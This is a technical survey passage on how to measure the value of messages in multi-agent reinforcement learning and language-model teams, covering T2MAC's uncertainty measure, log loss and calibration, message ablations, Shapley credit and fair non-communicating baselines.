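*T2MAC* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) uses the fall in a recipient's uncertainty to decide which agents should talk to each other. It calculates uncertainty from the total amount of evidence the recipient has, rather than as entropy.

An agent's network first produces a number $e^k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ available actions, representing the evidence in favour of that action. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters $\alpha^k$ of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of action probabilities, and it becomes more concentrated as the evidence grows. With $S = \sum_k \alpha^k$, the agent then calculates

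$$b^k = \frac{e^k}{S} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $b^k$ is the belief mass for action $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty mass. The belief masses for all actions and $u$ add up to 1. For example, an agent with two actions and evidence of 4 and 0.67 has $S = 6.67$, belief masses of 0.6 and 0.1, and an uncertainty mass of 0.3. An agent with no evidence has an uncertainty mass of 1.

Each agent also produces a separate set of evidence for every teammate, and this is the message it can send. Recipient $j$ combines the masses from sender $i$ with its own by Dempster's rule:

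$$b^k = \frac{(b_i^k + u_i)(b_j^k + u_j) - u_i u_j}{1-C} \qquad\qquad \hat{u}_j = \frac{u_i u_j}{1-C} \qquad\qquad C = \sum_{k \neq l} b_i^k b_j^l$$

$C$ measures the conflict between the two agents, which is large when they support different actions. The rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest so the masses add up to 1 again. The recipient converts the result back into evidence and chooses its action.

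The value of the message is the fall in the uncertainty mass:

$$v_{ij} = u_j - \hat{u}_j$$

During training, Sun and colleagues label a link between two agents "retain" if this value is above a fixed threshold and "cut" if it is below. A small selector network learns to predict these labels so a sender can choose its recipients before transmitting.

On StarCraft, T2MAC improved most on a team without communication while sending the smallest share of messages:

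| Method | Improvement | Share of messages sent | Improvement divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC | 37.2% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| MASIA | 30.2% | 100% | 30.2% |
| SMS | 27.9% | 66.7% | 41.8% |
| TarMAC | 17.0% | 100% | 17.0% |
| MAIC | 12.3% | 100% | 12.3% |

The last column is Sun and colleagues' measure of efficiency. It is not a net value, because it subtracts nothing for the messages sent. A team that improved by 1% after sending 1% of its messages would score 100%, higher than every method in the table.

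The improvement figures for T2MAC also reflect more than communication, because the baseline, QMIX, lacks both communication and T2MAC's Dirichlet layer. On one map, Sun and colleagues tested a version of T2MAC that kept this layer but sent no messages. It did better than QMIX, so some of the gain on that map came from the layer alone. A version in which every agent always sent its evidence to every other agent did considerably better still, and the full system, with its selector, did best.

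So on that map the team did better by leaving out some messages. This is not yet evidence for the value formula, because no variant picked the same share of messages at random.

### Why the T2MAC value is never negative

The formula has a property that a measure of value should not have for real, fallible agents: no message can score below zero. Each agent's masses add up to 1, so all the products of one agent's masses with the other's also add up to 1. Removing the conflicting products leaves

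$$1 - C = \sum_k b_i^k b_j^k + u_i + u_j(1 - u_i)$$

No term on the right is negative, so $1 - C$ is at least $u_i$ (and, by symmetry, at least $u_j$). The recipient's new uncertainty is its old uncertainty multiplied by $u_i/(1-C)$, which is at most 1, so the message cannot increase it. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) proves the same result for classifiers that combine several views of an object, and presents it as an advantage of the rule.

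For a team, it means that a false or irrelevant message also appears to reduce the recipient's uncertainty. Only the threshold can exclude it.

Suppose the recipient has belief masses of 0.6 and 0.1 for two actions, and the sender has 0.1 and 0.6. Both agents have an uncertainty mass of 0.3. The conflict is $C = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, so the new uncertainty mass is $0.09/0.63 = 0.143$. The new belief masses are both $0.27/0.63 = 0.429$. The recipient's uncertainty has fallen by more than half, but its two actions are now tied, whereas it clearly favoured the first before the message.

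Entropy moves the other way. It rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, because the average action probabilities under the recipient's Dirichlet distribution are 0.75 and 0.25 before the message and 0.5 each afterwards. The evidence totals are also odd, since the two agents began with 4.67 units each but the combination contains 12, more than their sum.

The value of this message is $0.3 - 0.143 = 0.157$. A message with masses identical to the recipient's would have a value of 0.198, even if both agents had drawn on the same observation. With a threshold of 0.18, T2MAC would cut this message, which conflicts with the recipient's opinion, and keep the one that repeats that opinion.

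This happens because the uncertainty mass measures only how little evidence there is, not whether the evidence favours one class over the others. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* acknowledges this with an example in which three classes each have a parameter of 6. The uncertainty mass is low, at 0.17, but the classifier has no basis for choosing among them. The paper's remedy is to penalise evidence for the wrong classes during training, which requires labelled answers that agents learning from reward do not usually have.

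Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object that uncertainty ought to rise when a classifier takes in an unreliable or conflicting opinion. They replace Dempster's rule with a form of averaging, under which the new uncertainty is

$$\hat{u}_j = \frac{2 u_i u_j}{u_i + u_j}$$

In the example above, the uncertainty mass would stay at 0.3, so the message would have a value of zero. Under this rule, a message can have a negative value if the sender is less certain than the recipient. But the formula doesn't account for conflict. Two agents that agree completely would also stay at 0.3, and a sender with an uncertainty of 0.1 would reduce the recipient's uncertainty to 0.15 however strongly the two disagreed.

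### Scoring beliefs against the truth

For one kind of decision, the value of a message is exactly the fall in entropy it produces. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) considers a decision-maker whose action is to state a probability for every possible outcome. Its loss, called log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so a confident forecast has a small loss if it is right and a very large one if it is wrong. Under log loss, the value of using one variable to predict another is the mutual information between them.

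Log loss also provides a check on entropy. A recipient's average log loss equals its average entropy if its beliefs are accurate, and the two separate if they are not. Suppose the two teammates in the sensor example send random reports, and the recipient trusts them as much as real readings:

| Reports | Average entropy | Average log loss | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 bits | 0.881 bits | 70.0% |
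| Two real readings | 0.695 bits | 0.695 bits | 78.4% |
| Two random reports | 0.755 bits | 1.086 bits | 60.0% |

The random reports lower the recipient's entropy by about two-thirds as much as the real ones do. Log loss shows the problem, because it ends up above 1 bit, the score the recipient would have gotten by ignoring every reading and always answering 50%.

Measuring how far a message moves the receiver's belief would not show whether the message was misleading. *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* (2025) describes a message that appears to give its receiver a full bit of information but makes the receiver's knowledge worse. The paper proposes measuring how much closer the message brings the receiver's belief to that of a better-informed sender. Log loss is similar but compares the receiver's belief with the truth, so it also works when the sender is wrong.

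To apply it, researchers record the recipient's belief just before and just after a message and score both against the true state, which a simulator can supply. The average fall in log loss shows whether messages made the recipient's beliefs more accurate. Log loss can fall even when a message makes the recipient less certain. If each action in the T2MAC example is equally likely to be right, reducing the recipient's confidence in one action from 0.75 to 0.5 lowers the average log loss from 1.21 bits to 1 bit.

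Log loss still does not replace team reward. In the sensor example, a single honest report lowers log loss from 0.881 to 0.781 bits but does not increase team reward.

### Calibration

When log loss is higher than entropy, poor calibration is usually the reason. An agent is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states a probability of 70%. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can be calibrated without being informative. In the sensor example, a recipient that ignored every reading and always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated.

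The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each. *MARGIN* (2026), which adjusts the confidence of several models while they work together, uses ten bins of equal width:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and placement of the bins can change which method scores best. Log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the stated probabilities, do not use bins.

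Pooling models, as *MARGIN* does within each group, creates another problem for teams. Suppose two agents both state 70% confidence, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their pooled ECE is zero, yet a recipient that relies on their stated confidence trusts one too little and the other too much. Pooling over time can mislead in the same way. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, with four language models and tasks of up to 50 steps, combining all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. The models' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

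Calibration errors matter more when confidence controls communication. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studies agents searching a grid for a target. In one of its protocols, an agent broadcasts when its entropy changes substantially, and recipients give more weight to senders with low entropy. An agent that becomes confident for a bad reason therefore sends more messages, and recipients give each one more weight.

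### Confidence in teams of language models

Language models assign a probability to every token they might write next, and one kind of entropy can be calculated directly from these probabilities. It measures uncertainty about wording. Lin and colleagues note that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so a model may split its probability between them even when it gives that answer a high probability overall.

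Token entropy helps to predict whether a team will succeed. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, tested five small open models on six sets of problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A single agent had the highest accuracy in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and problem set. Within each family of models, teams did worse when the underlying model's entropy on a problem was higher. But the Qwen models were more accurate than the Llama models despite having higher entropy, apparently because they checked and revised their answers before finishing. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, higher average entropy in the agents' reasoning was associated with success. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat entropy as a useful predictor, not a universal measure of uncertainty.

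Agreement within the team does not guarantee a correct answer either. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), accuracy rose from 74.2% at the lowest confidence level to 90.2% at the highest, but 6.4% of answers at the highest level still contained fabrications. Low entropy usually accompanied a correct consensus, but hostile participants could produce a consensus that was confident and wrong.

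Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents directly for calibration in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. In their system, MASCAL, one agent sends another its answer, its supporting evidence and a probability that the answer is right. Training rewards correct answers and a low squared error in the stated probability, and also includes a log-loss term. On questions that require several documents, this lowered the first agent's Brier score to 0.097, compared with 0.158 for an agent trained only to answer correctly.

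Fan and colleagues tried four arrangements. In two of them, the second agent continues a search using one or two reports. In the others, it reviews a complete answer to a problem in logic or mathematics. They also took the trained teams and either hid the first agent's confidence or replaced it with a random number. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Team | One report | Two reports | Logic review | Mathematics review |
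|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without confidence | 47.49 | 54.78 | 73.85 | 72.91 |
| MASCAL | 59.00 | 61.45 | 76.59 | 78.69 |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden | 50.00 | 54.98 | 76.28 | 77.42 |
| MASCAL, random confidence | 49.32 | 54.80 | 73.86 | 73.07 |

In the search tasks, MASCAL lost most of its advantage without the real confidence figures. In mathematics, hiding the confidence lowered performance by only 1.3 percentage points, because the second agent could still judge the solution itself. Replacing the confidence with random values lowered performance by 5.6 points, considerably more than hiding it.

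Fan and colleagues draw the same lesson from another test, in which they removed the log-loss term from training. With two reports, accuracy fell to 51.81%, below that of the team that passed no confidence. This evidence is weaker because they removed the term only from the second agent's training, so the confidence figures it received still came from a first agent trained to be calibrated. In the other three arrangements, the team without the term still beat the team that passed no confidence.

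## Removing or replacing messages in a trained team

In a test-time ablation, a researcher alters only the messages in a trained team and measures how the score changes. This is quick because the team needs no retraining, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the message. Fan and colleagues' mathematics team lost 1.3 percentage points when the researchers hid the first agent's confidence, but 5.6 when they replaced it with a random number.

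### What each replacement can show

The simplest intervention is to withhold the message. Many networks need a fixed number of inputs, so researchers often replace the message with zeros. They may also replace it with random noise that has the same mean and variance as real messages. Another option is to shuffle messages, so that the receiver gets a real message the sender produced for a different example. This message has a normal form but the wrong content. The most precise intervention is to change one fact the sender has observed and have it produce the message again.

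In the three-sensor example, the recipient chooses correctly 78.4% of the time with both teammates' reports and 70% of the time with neither, so the reports improve its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Shuffling the reports, so that each comes from a different example, makes them no better than random. A recipient that still trusts them is right 60% of the time, which is 18.4 points lower than with the real reports. The additional 10-point loss is harm from false reports, which the team would not suffer in normal use. Reversing one report changes the recipient's choice in 42% of cases, which proves that the recipient uses the report but not that the report improves its accuracy.

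The table below lists the main contrasts. In the last one, a control from *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), the recipient generates a message for itself through the same channel, with the same amount of computation.

| Contrast | What it identifies | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Real message minus no message | Benefit of messages to this trained team | The recipient may never have learned to manage without them |
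| Real minus zeros | The same benefit, plus any damage from the zeros | Zeros may be unlike anything in training |
| Real minus matched noise | Whether the message needs more than the right size | Noise can break the recipient |
| Real minus shuffled | Reliance on content from this example | Includes harm from false content |
| Shuffled minus no message | Effect of receiving any normal-looking message | General help and false content can cancel out |
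| One fact changed, against the original | Whether the decision follows that fact | Does not measure benefit |
| Real minus self-generated | What a separate agent adds | The two messages must take equal computation |

### Signalling without listening

Without intervening on the messages, a researcher can only look for statistical links between messages and behaviour. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that these links can be badly misleading. The paper distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do, from positive listening, in which the messages change what the recipient does. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

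Their agents played simple two-player games. In the smallest version, each agent chooses one of two actions, and a table gives both agents' rewards for every combination. The rewards are new random numbers in every round, and both agents see all of them. The agents exchange free messages, chosen from a set of four, and then act simultaneously. (Their interests overlap only partly, so they are not a team in the strict sense.)

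One common measure is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It was 0.202 in these games, compared with 0.001 for messages chosen at random, so the agents seemed to be announcing their intentions. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the recipient. These agents had a speaker consistency of 0.198 and earned practically the same reward, 1.42 compared with 1.43.

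The apparent communication was a by-product of shared network layers. Each agent used one network with two outputs, one for actions and one for messages. To produce good actions, the shared layers have to group situations by the action each one calls for, and a message output attached to those layers tends to follow the same grouping. Speaker consistency was 0.171 even when the message output received no training. With separate networks for actions and messages, it fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant. A classifier could predict an agent's action about as well without its message, because the rewards were already visible.

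Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening by the causal influence of communication. In a single game, they give the recipient each possible message in turn and record the recipient's action probabilities. They then compute the mutual information between message and action within that game and average it over many games.

The effect of messages should be measured within a single game. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. With random rewards, the best reply to a given announcement is one action in half the games and the other action in the rest. A tally across games would show no link between message and reply, even though the recipient relies on every message.

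Mutual information should be zero when messages have no effect. The published figures instead have a floor equal to the natural logarithm of the number of available messages, so only the excess over that floor counts as influence:

| Actions per agent | Messages available | Floor | Average influence | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 |
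| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 |

With two actions, the mutual information is at most 0.693 nats, so an excess of 0.022 is tiny. Someone who read 1.408 as the influence itself would wrongly conclude that the influence is large.

Lowe and colleagues also examined the weights on the recipients' message inputs. If these weights are all zero, a recipient cannot be using the messages, but large weights don't prove that it is. In these games, the message weights were about as large as the weights on the rewards, although the messages had hardly any effect.

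### Zeros and noise can break a recipient

Lowe and colleagues warn against measuring how much communication helps by setting the messages to zero and seeing whether the reward falls. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a network that has never received zeros may fail when it does, even if the real messages carried nothing useful. The researchers recommend using a retrained baseline instead.

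Noise carries the same risk. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trained one language model to carry out simulated household tasks using the hidden states of another model that had written a plan. These are the percentages of tasks completed by a small recipient (0.5 billion parameters) and a larger one (7 billion):

| Message | Small recipient | Larger recipient |
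|---|---|---|
| Real | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| None | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| From another task | 53.6% | 61.4% |
| Noise with matched spread, average of zero | 13.8% | 60.0% |
| Noise with matched spread and average | 44.5% | 65.7% |

For the small recipient, real messages appear to help by 47 points compared with noise that matches only their spread, but by only 11 points compared with silence. Matching their average as well removes most of the damage the noise does. The larger recipient was much less sensitive, so a kind of noise that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

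The shuffled messages have a different problem here, because Du and colleagues' training rewards the recipient for responding differently to messages from the right and wrong tasks. Some of the gap between those two rows may therefore reflect this part of the training rather than the usefulness of the plan.

### Reliance and benefit in *Hidden Messages*

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, applied nearly all of these interventions to one type of system. A diffusion language model starts from a masked text and revises it over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. Gazzaev and colleagues take a model's internal state during this process, compress it into four vectors of 128 numbers and pass them to a second model. They train only the small networks that write and read the messages, while the language models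 stay fixed.

Their most realistic test uses science questions with eight possible answers, each of which depends on two facts. Both agents see the question and the options. Each agent also sees one of the two facts, mixed with four distracting statements. The same agent always gives the final answer. Over 1,000 questions, with four rounds of messages, the results were:

| Message | Correct answers |
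|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Right message | 80.8% |
| Shuffled message | 46.8% |

The right message raised accuracy by 8.2 points compared with silence (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 10.7) and by 34.0 points compared with a shuffled message (30.7 to 37.2). The 25.8-point difference between these figures is the harm that a wrong message does to a recipient that could have answered alone. The 8.2-point gain is therefore closer to the benefit of communicating. The 34.0-point gap measures reliance on messages and would overstate that benefit about fourfold.

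The wrong messages were probably more harmful than randomly shuffled messages would have been. Gazzaev and colleagues took each one from a question with a different answer label, and they had trained the message writer to preserve the answer label. A wrong message may therefore push the team toward a particular wrong option.

Reliance and benefit are much closer when the recipient can do little alone. In a synthetic task, agents had to follow a chain of two to four facts split between them. A smaller model scored 8.6% with no message, 72.9% with the right one and 9.3% with a shuffled one. Accuracy without a message was already so low that a wrong message could hardly reduce it, so the right message beat no message and a shuffled message by almost the same amount, 64.3 and 63.6 points. Replacing the message with zeros, matched noise or the recipient's own message left accuracy near chance.

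In the same task, Gazzaev and colleagues also changed one fact on the sender's side while keeping the recipient's own input the same. The recipient's answer changed in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it became the answer that the new fact implied. These results show that the vectors carry that fact, even if no one can read them.

Even the 8.2-point gain on the science questions could come partly from extra practice rather than from the second agent's evidence. With the channel switched off, the recipient behaves exactly like the original model, so silence did not impair it. But the original model had no extra practice on these questions, whereas the message networks learned from 7,134 of them.

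### One late exchange or four repeated ones

The benefit also depends on when the messages arrive. In the comparison above, the agents exchanged messages four times while they were still processing their evidence. When they worked separately and exchanged messages only once, just before the decision, accuracy rose to 87.8%, which is 7.0 points higher than with four exchanges (4.4 to 9.6) and 15.2 points higher than with silence. The single late exchange also used a quarter of the transmissions and three passes through the models instead of nine.

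A different task gave the opposite result. One agent knew which of ten slots someone had requested, and the other had a table with a code for each slot. The first agent had to communicate the slot before the second could send back the code. Accuracy was 100% with repeated exchanges but only 10.8% with a single late exchange, close to the 9.8% with no message. The late exchange failed because the second agent could no longer look up the right code by then.

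Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that agents should wait to communicate if each can interpret its own evidence alone, and communicate early if one agent's next step depends on the other's. On the science questions, they think early messages carried incomplete states that disrupted the recipient's own work. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. A small benefit in an ablation can mean that useful evidence arrived at the wrong time. If they had tested only the repeated schedule, they would have found about half of the available gain.

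### Whether the recipient needs the message

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) compared tasks that the agent receiving messages cannot do alone with tasks that it can. They mainly studied LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one language model pass key-value caches from one copy to the next.

In the first kind of task, the sender sees four invented names, each paired with an invented word. The recipient sees one of the words and must choose the matching name from four options. Cheng and colleagues tried this on LatentMAS and two other systems. C2C uses a trained converter so that the sender and recipient can be different models, and KVComm passes on only some of the model's layers (11 of 36 here). Each percentage below covers 1,500 answers:

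| Message | LatentMAS | C2C | KVComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| Same format, no useful facts | 24.3% | 21.3% | 23.8% |
| Shuffled | 11.1% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 6.0% | 24.3% |

With LatentMAS, the useful facts raised accuracy by 75.7 points, from roughly the level of guessing to 100%. Accuracy was 88.9 points higher with the original messages than with shuffled ones. This difference is larger because shuffled messages misled the recipient, and about 64% of the recipient's answers then matched the example that the message came from. The difference was largest, at 98.2 points, when the messages were replaced with zeros.

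C2C is a clear case of the problem Lowe and colleagues warned about. Replacing its messages with zeros caused a 17-point drop, but the real messages did not beat shuffled ones by more than chance could explain, so the drop alone does not show that they carried anything useful. KVComm's real messages beat shuffled ones by 9 points, so they did carry some of the evidence. When Cheng and colleagues put the facts in the recipient's prompt as text, accuracy was at least 99.8% in all three cases, so the problem was in the channels. They tested only one configuration of each system, and other configurations might transmit more.

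The second kind of task came from standard sets of questions in mathematics, science and medicine, which the recipient can often answer without help. On these questions, LatentMAS did almost as well with shuffled messages as with real ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the medical questions was 75.2% with real messages and 74.8% with shuffled ones. Replacing the messages with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, and replacing them with matched noise lowered it to zero. The noise result at least shows that the messages reach the recipient, so a disconnected channel does not explain the tiny effect of shuffling.

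A failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers set a margin in advance and claim equivalence only if the data rule out a true effect outside it. They set the margin at 2.8 points, based on the average gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported over a text-based version. All seven combinations of question set and Qwen3 model passed, though in one, the 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, real messages still had a 1.5-point advantage. With a model from another family, the tests found no advantage but did not establish equivalence.

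These results limit how much the right content can help on such questions, but they don't show what would happen without any message. The 14.7-point loss from zeros could mean that any normal-looking cache helps the recipient, or that zeros harm it. A condition with no message would help separate the two explanations.

Zhang and Emu included that condition in their own tests of LatentMAS. They split the total effect of a message into two parts:

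$$\underbrace{U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{shuffled}} - U_{\text{none}})}_{\text{any message}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{shuffled}})}_{\text{right content}}$$

$U$ is the average score. The results, in percentage points, include the self-generated message as well:

| Questions and model | Total effect | Any message | Right content | Real minus self-generated |
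|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 | −2.00 |
| Competition mathematics, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |

In the first row, communication has no overall benefit because two effects oppose each other. Receiving a message hurt the recipient's performance, while the right content recovered most of that loss. The recipient did at least as well with a message it had generated itself, so there is no sign that it needed a second agent.

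On competition mathematics, more than half of the gain remained when the message came from a different problem. With the larger model, the recipient scored about 8 points higher with such a message than with its own message about the right problem. So a gain over a self-generated message does not prove that the sender supplied evidence about the problem.

The samples are small, with 60 and 40 competition problems for the two models, and many of the intervals include zero. On school mathematics, which both studies tested, Zhang and Emu estimate that the right content raises the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 5.17 points and lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's by 2.29. Cheng and colleagues, with many more answers, got 1.52 and 0.00. The studies used different questions and settings, but Cheng and colleagues' larger samples are a good reason to expect effects near their smaller figures.

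Researchers can run similar tests on written messages. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied language models playing repeated two-player games. Letting the players exchange a sentence before each round cut the rate at which they switched actions from 63.8% to 18.9%. To investigate why, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with the partner's sentence replaced by unrelated text, sometimes labelled as the partner's message and sometimes not. Comparing the real sentence with unrelated text under the same label isolates the effect of the content, and comparing the unrelated text with and without the label isolates the effect of seeming to hear from the partner. Text has no natural equivalent of zeros or noise, and an empty or irrelevant message can still change how a language model behaves.

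### Dividing credit among several messages

The interventions described so far alter everything the recipient receives. To find out which message mattered, researchers often remove one message at a time and measure how much the team's performance drops. This method, called leave-one-out attribution, gives misleading results when messages depend on each other.

In the three-sensor example, removing either report lowers the recipient's success rate from 0.784 to 0.700, a loss of 0.084. Removing both lowers it by the same amount. The leave-one-out scores for the two reports therefore add up to 0.168, twice the loss from removing both.

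The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this double counting. It adds the messages one by one, in every possible order, and gives each message its average contribution. With $n$ messages in the set $N$, and $v(C)$ for the team's gain when the recipient has only the messages in $C$, the value of message $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{j\}) - v(C)\big]$$

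In the example, a report adds nothing when it comes first and 0.084 when it comes second. Each report comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.042.

When messages duplicate each other, leave-one-out errs in the other direction and gives them too little credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so all three get zero credit. Shapley values divide the 14 points equally, giving each agent about 4.7.

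This is fairer, but it hides that two of the agents are unnecessary. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example of two identical models that are worth 1 whether the team uses one or both. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the team could drop either one without loss. Suppose these are messages that cost 0.3 each. Going by Shapley values, the team would send both, for a net value of 0.4, while going by leave-one-out, it would send neither. The best choice is to send just one, for a net value of 0.7, and finding it requires comparing sets of messages.

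Credit also depends on what replaces a missing message. *Agents that Matter* (2026) defines both leave-one-out and Shapley values relative to a chosen intervention. In the three-sensor example, shuffling either report instead of removing it still causes a loss of 0.084, but shuffling both causes a loss of 0.184. The Shapley value of each report rises from 0.042 to 0.092 because it now includes credit for the report not being false.

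Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Communication via Shapley Message Value*, use this kind of credit to choose which messages an agent should request. For recipient $i$, the value of a set of messages $C$ is

$$v_i(C) = k_i(s)\,\big[Q_i(s, a_i^{C}) - Q_i(s, a_i^{\varnothing})\big]$$

Here $a_i^{C}$ is the action the recipient takes with those messages, and $a_i^{\varnothing}$ is the action it takes with none. The factor $k_i(s)$ converts the recipient's own value into its share of the team's. The critic evaluates both actions in the same true state $s$, so a message that leaves the action unchanged scores zero. This avoids the error in SeqComm-DFL's score, which compares forecasts made under different beliefs. Unlike Frankel and Kamenica's measure, this score can be negative, since a message can lead the recipient to a worse action.

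The number of possible sets of messages doubles with every extra teammate, so Xue and colleagues estimate each Shapley value from a small random sample, usually of two sets. They also drop messages at random throughout training, so that the recipient is more likely to act sensibly with any subset of them. Because an agent cannot see the true state during a task, a small network learns to predict the Shapley values from the agent's own observation. The agent then requests messages only from teammates with a positive predicted value.

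In one test, several listeners each had to reach their own partner on a grid, and only that partner's messages were useful. With two to five pairs, agents learned to request close to the ideal share of messages, and they did better than agents that received everything. On two StarCraft maps where agents see little, the method learned faster than NDQ and ended up ahead of the other methods. On a third map, where agents see more, QMIX did better than the method even though it uses no communication. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the values are only as accurate as the critic. The formula also leaves out the cost of the message.

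### A checklist for test-time ablations

1. Report the score with the real message, with no message and with a shuffled message, not only the differences. If the aim is to estimate benefit, compare with no message, provided that the recipient can handle silence.

2. Use the same examples in every condition and compare the results example by example. In Gazzaev and colleagues' test on science questions, this gave an interval of about ±2.5 points around the 8.2-point gain. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would have given about ±3.7, and it would take more than twice as many questions to make up the difference.

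3. Run several random seeds and state what they vary. Cheng and colleagues' seeds change only how the recipient samples its answers, and Gazzaev and colleagues' intervals reflect only the choice of questions. If the team learned its messages, train it several times as well, because one training run may have been lucky.

4. Give each example several shuffled messages and average the results, as Zhang and Emu do with four. Record whether the shuffled messages point to different answers, since this affects how much harm they do.

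5. Give confidence intervals for the differences. To claim that messages make no practical difference, set a margin beforehand and run an equivalence test. None of Zhang and Emu's main intervals for the value of the right content fell within their margin of 1 point, so even their smallest effects do not show that the content was worthless. With several comparisons, correct for the number of tests.

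6. Check the procedure itself. Replacing a message with an identical copy should change nothing. In a task that the recipient cannot do alone, giving it the evidence directly should produce a high score.

7. Count unusable answers as wrong and report how many there were. If they become much more common with zeros or noise, the intervention has probably broken the recipient, and the fall in score is not a measure of what the message was worth.

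## Comparing with teams that do not communicate, at equal cost

A test-time ablation measures how much a trained team depends on its messages, but it does not show whether the channel was worth building, because a team trained without one may learn another way to coordinate.

Wang and colleagues' three scanners, from the test of NDQ, show how silencing a trained team can overstate the value of communication. With messages, the team averages 15 points per step. Suppose a researcher turns off the channel, and scanner 1, which has learned to wait for a message, stops scanning. Scanners 2 and 3 still locate the target in area 2 whenever there is one. On the other half of the steps, scanner 2 scans area 1 alone and locates nothing. The average falls to 7.5, so by this ablation, the messages are worth 7.5 points per step. But a team trained without messages can average 12.5, as QMIX did, so to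 someone deciding whether to build the channel, it is worth only 2.5 points per step.

### A fair retrained baseline

The retrained baseline has to be a good team without messages. If it had learned to scan area 1 every time, it would have averaged 10 points, and the channel would have looked twice as valuable as it is. Communication systems often have extra settings that their designers tune carefully, such as the weight $\beta$ in NDQ, so the baseline should get as many tuning trials and training steps as the communicating team.

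Network size matters too, because the layers that write and read messages can help by themselves. One solution is to keep those layers but return each agent's message to its sender. The network's size and computation then stay the same, but no evidence passes between agents. The baseline should also keep any auxiliary losses (extra training objectives) that still make sense without messages. T2MAC shows why such details matter, since a version without communication that kept its evidence layer still beat the usual baseline.

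Each condition again needs several training runs. The unit of analysis is the run, not the episode, because extra test episodes make one run's score more precise but don't show how much runs differ.

Comparison with even a well-built baseline measures only the total gain from having the channel. Finding which messages produced the gain takes ablations or Shapley values. The comparison also cannot separate useful evidence from help with training. In a system like DIAL, the training signals that pass through the channel could improve the agents' networks even if the finished team hardly needs its messages. Such a team would beat its retrained baseline but lose little without its messages. If a team loses a lot in the ablation but does no better than the baseline, it has come to rely on a channel it did not need.

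### Controls for teams of language models

Language-model teams often work without any joint training, so the alternative to a channel is usually another use of the same computation. Three controls cover the main possibilities:

| Control | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| One agent with the team's total token budget | Whether dividing the work beats thinking for longer |
| Independent answers put to a vote | Whether messages beat more attempts |
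| One agent given all the evidence | What the team loses by keeping its evidence divided |

A vote among as many agents as the team has is usually much cheaper than a discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers use the same number of tokens as a debate. Suppose $K$ agents answer in each of $T$ rounds and, from the second round on, also read the other agents' latest answers. If the answer makes up a share $r$ of the tokens in a single attempt (the prompt is the rest), the debate costs as much as

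$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

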